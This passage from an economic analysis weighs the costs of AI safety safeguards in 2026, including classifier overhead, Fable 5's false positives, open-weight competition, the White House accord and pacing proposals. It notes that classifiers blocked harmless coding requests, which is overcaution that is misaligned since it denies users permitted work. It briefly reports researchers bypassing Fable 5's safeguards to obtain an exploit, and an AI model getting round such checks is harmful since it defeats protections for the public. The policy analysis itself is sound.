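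Anthropic's net revenue retention was also about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who had left. Customers who resented the safeguards were evidently not leaving in large numbers, but the accounts don't show whether customers would have spent even more without the safeguards.

### Open-weight models take usage but little money

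If safety costs were driving customers away, open-weight models should benefit most, because anyone can run them without classifiers. Menlo Ventures found that open-weight models' share of business usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, but their share of spending was still only 4 percent.

If open-weight models account for 19 percent of usage and 4 percent of spending, and closed models account for the rest, then a unit of closed-model usage costs about 5.6 times as much as a unit of open-weight usage. If every closed developer passed on a 20 percent overhead by raising prices 4 percent, that ratio would rise to about 5.9. Customers already paying 5.6 times as much are unlikely to leave because of that increase, and any who left to save money would have left without it.

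Customers also choose open-weight models for reasons besides price. According to Sacra, the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor could adapt the model to its own product and control its costs. American hosts also sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and promise not to keep customers' data.

That promise may matter more to some buyers than the price of a classifier. Anthropic was criticized for telling Fable users that it would keep their data for 30 days. Kitson reports that Kharazian suggested Fable had struggled because of its cost and its strict data-storage terms. Developers need some record of what people asked in order to investigate misuse. If that was why Anthropic kept the data, any sales it lost over the terms are a cost of safety that would not appear in figures for compute overhead.

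### Blocked requests in Fable 5

Compute figures also leave out the harm from false positives, and the clearest example is again Fable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent suspicious requests to an older model. This reportedly happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions but still drew complaints. Within days, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere.

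Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic admitted that it also flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). When it blocked a request, the user got a notice and Opus 4.8 answered instead.

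False positives hurt Anthropic most in coding. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. A programmer who has paid for the best model but gets an older one while fixing a bug has a good reason to use a rival's product, and probably already has an account there.

To estimate roughly how quickly these requests add up, suppose a developer answers 100 requests at $10 each with an 80 percent margin, for a gross profit of $800. The fallback model has the same margin and costs 40 percent as much, which is the price ratio between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

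| Change | Lost gross profit | Share of $800 |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% compute overhead on every request | $2.00 | 0.25% |
| One request in 100 goes to the cheaper model, at the cheaper price | $4.80 | 0.6% |
| One request in 100 goes to the cheaper model, free of charge | $8.80 | 1.1% |

Even if no customers cancel, diverting 1 percent of requests costs more than twice as much as a 1 percent compute overhead, and more than four times as much if the developer doesn't charge for the diverted requests. The 5 percent figure for Fable is a share of sessions, and a session can contain dozens of requests, so Fable probably diverted well under 5 percent of requests.

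Anthropic reportedly did not charge for blocked requests at first, then began charging again for some categories in September. Not charging gives the developer a reason to block fewer harmless requests, since it bears the cost of those mistakes, but it also lets attackers probe the classifier for free. Charging makes customers pay even when their harmless requests are refused, which effectively raises the price for those customers alone.

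The June withdrawal is evidence that safeguards can protect sales as well as cost money. Anthropic couldn't sell its best general model for 19 days because the government thought its safeguards were too weak. A stricter classifier at launch would have annoyed more programmers, but it might have avoided the suspension. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards should weigh their cost against the chance of losing weeks of sales.

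### Customers that Anthropic turned away

Anthropic has lost one very large customer because of limits it set on the use of its models. It refused to agree that they could be used for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after that refusal, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

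Anthropic lost the contract because it refused the government's terms, not because of compute costs. Agreeing would not have reduced its compute use, and a competitor running the same classifiers without Anthropic's limits could have kept the contract. Businesses in Ramp's data kept signing up with Anthropic after the dispute, so any damage to its reputation among private companies was small or slow to appear.

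If Anthropic strictly enforced all its rules, it would lose additional revenue, far more than it now spends on safety compute. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, several times what the classifiers can have cost. Some of these customers probably broke commercial rules that have little to do with safety, for example by reselling access.

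Anthropic might get some of that revenue back. While compute was scarce, every customer it cut off freed chips for others, and many paying customers were complaining about usage limits. Enforcement therefore costs the least during a shortage, although that is also when running classifiers costs the most.

### Why market shares can't isolate the effect of safety

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144 percent in the previous quarter, and OpenAI gained ground. Someone who thinks being careful is a handicap could blame Fable's stricter classifier and its data rules.

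In the same quarter, however, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, added monitoring with a 20 percent overhead and extended that monitoring to customers. If we judge by compute, the developer that became more careful was the one that sped up. Both readings are weak evidence, because at least four other things changed in those months.

- Model quality. Mowshowitz wrote that people disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Kharazian credited OpenAI's growth partly to how much developers liked its new products.
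- Price. OpenAI cut its API prices aggressively, and its low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna was third on OpenRouter by tokens in mid-August, when Claude Opus 5 was ninth.
- Supply. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable for part of June, and its customers often ran into usage limits.
- Competition with its own customers. Spellbook, a company that sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product of its own.

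Safety also affects some of these factors. The government's objections to Fable's safeguards reduced its supply, and a classifier that sends requests to an older model makes the product worse. A researcher who held quality and supply constant to isolate the effect of safety would miss part of that effect.

Developers also adjust their safety commitments in response to competition, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. If a company drops its most expensive commitments before they drive customers away, its market share reflects only the commitments it kept, and those will look affordable.

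Finally, the effect may be too small to see. A 1 percent overhead should reduce Anthropic's usage by about 0.2 percent if it passes the cost on to customers. By comparison, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in October alone.

### An experiment that could

Comparing two groups of customers who use the same model at the same price, with only the safeguards differing, would settle whether safeguards reduce sales. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and have different safeguards, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations, such as those that defend critical infrastructure. Any difference in how much the two groups buy would therefore mostly reflect differences between the customers.

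A developer could run a proper test by assigning its business customers to groups at random. It should assign whole companies, because a company usually picks its supplier for all its staff, and follow them for at least six months, because a business may take that long to switch. Three groups would separate the costs:

- one with the existing safeguards
- one with an additional classifier that runs but never blocks anything, so that customers notice only the delay
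- one with the same classifier switched on, so that it also blocks requests

The difference in spending and cancellations between the first two groups measures the effect of delay, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of blocking. The developer already knows what the classifier's compute costs. If it also raised the price for half of the companies in each group by enough to cover that compute, it would learn how many customers it loses by passing the cost on.

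The test only adds a safeguard to those every customer already has, so the developer doesn't have to switch off its weapons classifiers for a random third of customers, which no responsible developer would do. The developer could also use the test to compare two settings of the same classifier, both strict enough to be safe.

Outsiders could roughly estimate how much revenue a safety change costs a developer by comparing customers it affects more with customers it affects less. Suppose a developer tightens a classifier that mostly flags code, and over the next three months spending falls 3 percent among coding customers and rises 2 percent among customer-service users of the same model. If spending in the two groups had been growing at the same rate before, the classifier probably cost about 5 percent of coding revenue. Fable's return in July is a poor test because the model had been off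 the market until that day. Ramp began tracking AI spending by department in November, so outsiders could make this comparison the next time a developer changes a classifier without also changing the model or the price.

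## Will the cost gap between careful and less careful developers last?

Safety costs put a developer at a lasting disadvantage only if its rivals' costs stay lower. If every developer had a 20 percent safety overhead, none would be behind because of it, but a developer with a 1 percent overhead stays slightly behind for as long as its rivals have none. The gap will probably close for checks that protect customers, because customers will pay for them. It is more likely to last for checks that protect outsiders, such as weapons classifiers, unless a rule makes every developer run them. The agreements that American developers had signed by December 2026 did not clearly impose such a rule.

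### The same percentage of a smaller bill

Better chips and software make classifiers cheaper to run, but they make the main model cheaper too. If the developer that charges $10 for a batch of queries, spends $3 serving it and adds a 20 percent overhead sees both costs halve every year, then after one year it spends $1.50 on serving, and the overhead falls from $0.60 to $0.30 but is still 20 percent of the serving cost.

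| Year | Cost of serving | Cost of safety | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | 60 cents | 20% |
| 1 | $1.50 | 30 cents | 20% |
| 2 | 75 cents | 15 cents | 20% |
| 3 | 37.5 cents | 7.5 cents | 20% |

After three years the developer pays 7.5 cents more per batch than a rival with no safeguards. If it still charged $10, that extra cost would be less than 1 percent of its gross profit. But if competition also halved the price every year, the extra cost would still be 8.6 percent of gross profit, as it was at the start. The second outcome is more likely because AI prices have been falling quickly.

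The gap in dollars matters more to a customer who is thinking of leaving. In the earlier example, a business could save $6,000 a year by spending $5,000 to switch to a rival. If prices halve and the business buys the same number of answers, switching would save it only $3,000 a year, and it may not bother. If it buys twice as many answers, it would again save $6,000. Customers' spending on Anthropic's models has grown rapidly, so falling costs are unlikely to close the gap by themselves.

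### Methods that rivals can copy

The gap can also close if rivals become more careful. Anthropic published the design that cut the overhead of its weapons classifiers from about 24 percent to about 1 percent, and other developers can use it.

Suppose one developer has the new design, a second still runs the old classifiers and a third runs none. If the second developer copies the design, its overhead falls to 1 percent and the first loses its large cost advantage over the second. Both still have 1 percentage point more overhead than the third. Publishing a cheap method therefore evens out costs among developers that already run safeguards, but it closes the gap with a careless developer only if that developer adopts the method.

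The careless developer now needs much less reason to adopt a classifier. It might refuse to add 24 percent to its costs but accept 1 percent to win one large customer or avoid a scandal. It would still have to train a probe on its own model, pay people to attack it and decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block. Having no classifier may also help it attract programmers who are tired of blocked requests.

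Many developers have promised some care. Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In all the policies METR first studied, when to add safeguards depended on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

When capability thresholds trigger safeguards, the leading developer starts paying for them first. OpenAI expanded its monitoring when it concluded that Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems, while a rival with a weaker model had no reason to do so yet. If the rival keeps its own safety commitments when it catches up, the gap lasts about as long as OpenAI's lead. But the rival may not keep them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety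 frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

### When the buyer bears the harm

A careful developer doesn't fall behind if customers pay extra for its care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* examines when customers would do this. In its model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider bears none of these losses directly.

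The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

cost = a + b / nᵝ

Here n is the amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much accidents add to that cost when there is little safety data. The exponent β measures how fast this added cost falls as the data grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the added cost.

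The provider can charge more for a safer model because the agency saves money by using it. Suppose accidents cost the agency $100,000 a year and better training would reduce this to $60,000. The agency would pay up to $40,000 more for the safer model, and if the two sides bargain equally well, the fee rises by $20,000.

Suppose ten agencies, each in a different city, would save a total of $400,000 if their provider did more training. The provider would collect only another $200,000 in fees, so if the training costs $300,000, the provider won't do it. The paper calls this a collective-action problem. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

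Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so it gains more from its own safety training than the industry does. Suppose five agencies sell close substitutes, 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. By the paper's formulas, a cost saving at one agency raises that agency's profit 3.7 times as much as it raises the whole industry's, because most of the gain is profit taken from rivals. If β is 1 and the agencies do some of their own training, each has about 1.9 times as much safety data as would be best for the industry's profits. But tougher competition also leaves agencies with less profit to protect, which can reduce safety training overall.

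The main model has only one provider, so it leaves out the careless competitor that matters most here. An appendix considers several providers and open-weight models. An agency with an alternative can bargain for a lower fee, but the provider chooses the same amount of safety training. This result holds only if switching is costly, for example because an agency has built its software around one model. Otherwise, providers cut their prices until none makes a profit.

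That result is more reassuring about safety training than about classifiers. By the time a provider negotiates the fee, it has already paid for the training and can't save money by undoing it. A classifier costs money on every query, and the provider can switch it off when a large customer threatens to leave.

The same kind of bargaining determines who bears the cost of a classifier that the agency doesn't value. If the classifier adds 10 cents to the cost of a batch, the two sides have 10 cents less to share, and with equal bargaining power each loses 5. But if the agency can switch freely to an equally good offer from a provider with no classifier, the careful provider must bear all 10 cents or lose the agency's business.

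### When outsiders bear it

The paper covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, which are why developers run weapons classifiers. The difference between the two matters more to a buyer than the size of the overhead. Suppose a shop pays $10,000 a year for a chatbot that answers a million questions, and one answer in 100,000 contains a mistake that costs the shop $500. Those mistakes cost the shop $5,000 a year.

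| Check | Added to the shop's bill | Saved by the shop | Will the shop pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of costly mistakes | $2,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Blocks help with weapons | $100 | $0 | Not out of self-interest |

The check for mistakes adds 20 times as much to the bill as the weapons classifier, but a developer that offers it should gain customers. The classifier, though, could leave its developer with a small, lasting disadvantage. Some buyers will prefer a developer that runs one, because they care about the harm an attack would do or don't want to be named in a story about one, but a rival can skip the classifier and sell only to the other buyers.

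Legal liability could make developers take harm to outsiders into account, but only if it covers harm that nobody pays for now. Another appendix to the paper finds that moving an existing liability from the agencies to the provider only raises the access fee to cover it. A new liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If many would happen anyway, it mainly makes AI less profitable, which can reduce safety investment.

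Classifiers prevent some misuse, so new liability should encourage developers to run them. But liability would not cover all the harm from a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

### The accord and the pacing proposals

If a rule required all developers to run a weapons classifier, they would all bear the cost and could pass most of it on in their prices. Governments and companies discussed several industry-wide rules in 2026, but most concerned audits or the speed of research.

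On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological threats
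- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and contains no penalties. In December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That deadline is 31 December, and control standards and board reviews have January dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 (Sputnik, 2026, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*).

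None of the four layers requires a company to check every query. An auditor's fee and a board committee's work don't grow with the number of queries. Internal controls could add to the cost of each query if a company monitors live traffic, but another company might rely on tests before release. The January standards could require some monitoring of live traffic. But only six companies signed, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot could ignore the standards, as could small American hosts.

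Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also reportedly planning a standards body. It could help most by setting a test, such as how many hours of expert attack a weapons safeguard must withstand, and letting each developer find the cheapest way to pass. It is unclear whether the body would cover checks on individual queries. Competition law could hinder any such cooperation. Gan notes that the accord's plan for companies to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, although American guidance weighs the benefits of joint standards against their harms instead of banning them outright.

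Proposals to "pace" AI would slow the development of more capable models. Amodei argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, another of his 2026 essays. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises his case as buying a year or two for safety research and testing. The paper also lists four options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all compute serving customers
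- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a delay, for example of nine months, before a company may use a new model for its own AI research
- a limit on the risk each company creates, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors

Only the minimum shares and the pause directly set how much compute goes to customers, and neither requires checks on customers' queries. Running a classifier would presumably count as serving customers, so a developer without one could meet the 70 percent minimum just as easily. The risk limit could lead to more checks if assessors thought a company needed them.

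Pacing could still make per-query checks cheaper for developers that are short of compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move compute from that research to serving customers or safety work. More compute for customers would ease the shortage that makes safeguards expensive for developers with high margins.

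### Should customers or research give up the compute?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research, the work of building stronger models. The paper is about safety research rather than checks on queries, but all of this work uses the same chips.

The model covers a future period of very fast progress, from when AI can automate the engineering behind AI research to when it outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

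If the lab frees up compute for safety by cutting what it uses to serve customers, they get less service now, but new models arrive on time. If it cuts capability research instead, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new model, but customers wait longer for better models. Customers also wait longer for the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs its research chips and could use them to serve customers.

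The choice depends mainly on how many of those chips customers could use after the period ends. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. If customers could use more than that, they benefit a lot from finishing on time, so the lab should take the compute from their share now. If they could use less, the lab should take some from research too. The table shows the best fixed split in the two extreme cases, when the total loss to customers is limited to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period.

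| Split of compute | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers could later use all the freed chips | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers could later use none of them | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

In the middle row, customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, because in the model they drop the least useful work first. The 75 percent starting figure is an assumption from the AI Futures Project. Starting from 25 percent instead lowers all the risks but does not change the threshold.

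Other assumptions do change the answer. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, a small cut to it causes little delay, and the extra safety compute should come from research in either case. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from research. But that 73 percent includes serving free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

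The model's equations also give a rough estimate of the delay if a lab takes the compute for per-query checks from research. Suppose paying customers use 27 percent of a lab's compute and research uses the other 73 percent. A 20 percent overhead on customers' queries takes 5.4 percent of the total, which leaves 67.6 percent for research. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so this lab would finish the 18-month period about 13 days late. A 1 percent overhead would delay it by less than a day.

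A lab could take the compute from research and keep its prices and service unchanged today, but if it did so alone, it would lose those 13 days, about a third of a typical lead by Barclays' estimate.

Gan's paper on competing labs shows how little one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. In the paper, three labs race for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If one nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three follow the same rule, the risk falls to 6 percent.

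More safety research doesn't remove the reason to race. When every lab in Gan's model must put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. These labs earn nothing from serving customers, which makes them more willing to race than real companies would be, so the risk figures illustrate an incentive and are not forecasts. They do support Gan's conclusion that the White House accord, which doesn't limit speed, would not slow the race.

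### Do common rules favour large firms?

A common objection to such rules is that only large firms can afford them. Established American cement makers gained when clean-air rules raised the cost of entering their industry. For digital businesses, the most relevant evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the European Union. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of that increase came from Google and Facebook gaining relative to the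 rest.

The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study is good evidence that a privacy rule can quickly push business towards large firms, but weaker evidence that the shift lasts. Websites may have kept Google because they trusted it to comply, rather than because small vendors couldn't afford compliance. Businesses that were responsible for their AI supplier's safeguards might choose a well-known developer for the same reason.

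*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing company to estimate what the GDPR cost firms that hold data. After the law took effect, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms. The paper estimates that this was equivalent to a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. Firms cut their computing too because data and computing are hard to substitute for each other.

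This cost is more like that of a classifier than that of an audit, because it rises with the amount of data a firm holds. The result suggests that a common rule can noticeably reduce use even when it puts no firm at a disadvantage to its local rivals. We can't tell much from the average about whether small firms suffer more than large ones.

Safety costs that grow with use put small firms at less of a disadvantage than fixed costs do. An audit can cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, while the compute cost of running a classifier rises and falls with sales. Suppose a large developer spends $10 billion a year on serving customers and a small host spends $10 million. The table uses invented figures to show each cost as a share of that spending.

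| Cost | Large developer | Small host |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and reports at $5 million a year | 0.05% | 50% |
| Ready-made classifier with a 20% overhead | 20% | 20% |
| Custom classifier with a 1% overhead, plus $5 million a year for engineers | 1.05% | 51% |

The audits would ruin the small host, while the ready-made classifier costs both firms the same share of their spending. But the large developer can avoid most of that 20 percent cost by paying engineers to build something more efficient. This is worthwhile only for a firm that spends more than about $26 million a year on serving customers, so the small host has to keep using the ready-made classifier. A rule that requires only per-query checks can therefore still favour large firms, because they can replace most of a per-query cost with a fixed engineering cost. The host's thinner profit margin adds to its disadvantage.

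Large developers could reduce this advantage by releasing efficient safeguards along with their open-weight models. A probe built once for a popular open-weight model would work for every host of that model, since they all run the same parameters.

### The charge against the leading laboratories

Critics suspect leading developers want safety rules partly to protect their businesses. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage. A law requiring expensive safeguards could hurt those models most, since their main attraction is price and their developers can't control how people run them.

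The technology analyst Thompson (2026) makes a similar point about pacing in *Frontier Overhangs*. He believes Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but argues that slower progress would also solve several business problems for the leading laboratories. Models are improving so fast that they create what he calls overhangs, and a slowdown would give the companies time to reduce them. Thompson rejects the catastrophic forecasts behind the proposal, so he has less reason than most safety researchers to think the benefits justify slowing down.

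The laboratories can reply that they took on some of these costs before anyone required them to. Anthropic ran weapons classifiers when it was not required to, and its share-offering prospectus describes delaying releases and limiting access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei's argument that a company can gain by dropping its classifiers also holds regardless of his motives.

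But a company can sincerely want a rule and still prefer the version that hurts its rivals most. A better test is who would pay under the rule as written. The White House accord passes this test for now, because it binds only the six large companies that signed it. But its text suggests that the steps might later become law, and a small host could not afford fixed costs like auditors and board committees.

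Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as many regulations do. But in AI, this would exempt many of the hosts whose customers can switch most easily, so a careful host would still compete with hosts that run no safeguards. Lawmakers could avoid most of that problem within one country by requiring even small companies to run a free, ready-made safeguard, and auditing only the largest developers. The requirement would not cover hosts abroad or people who download a model and run it themselves.
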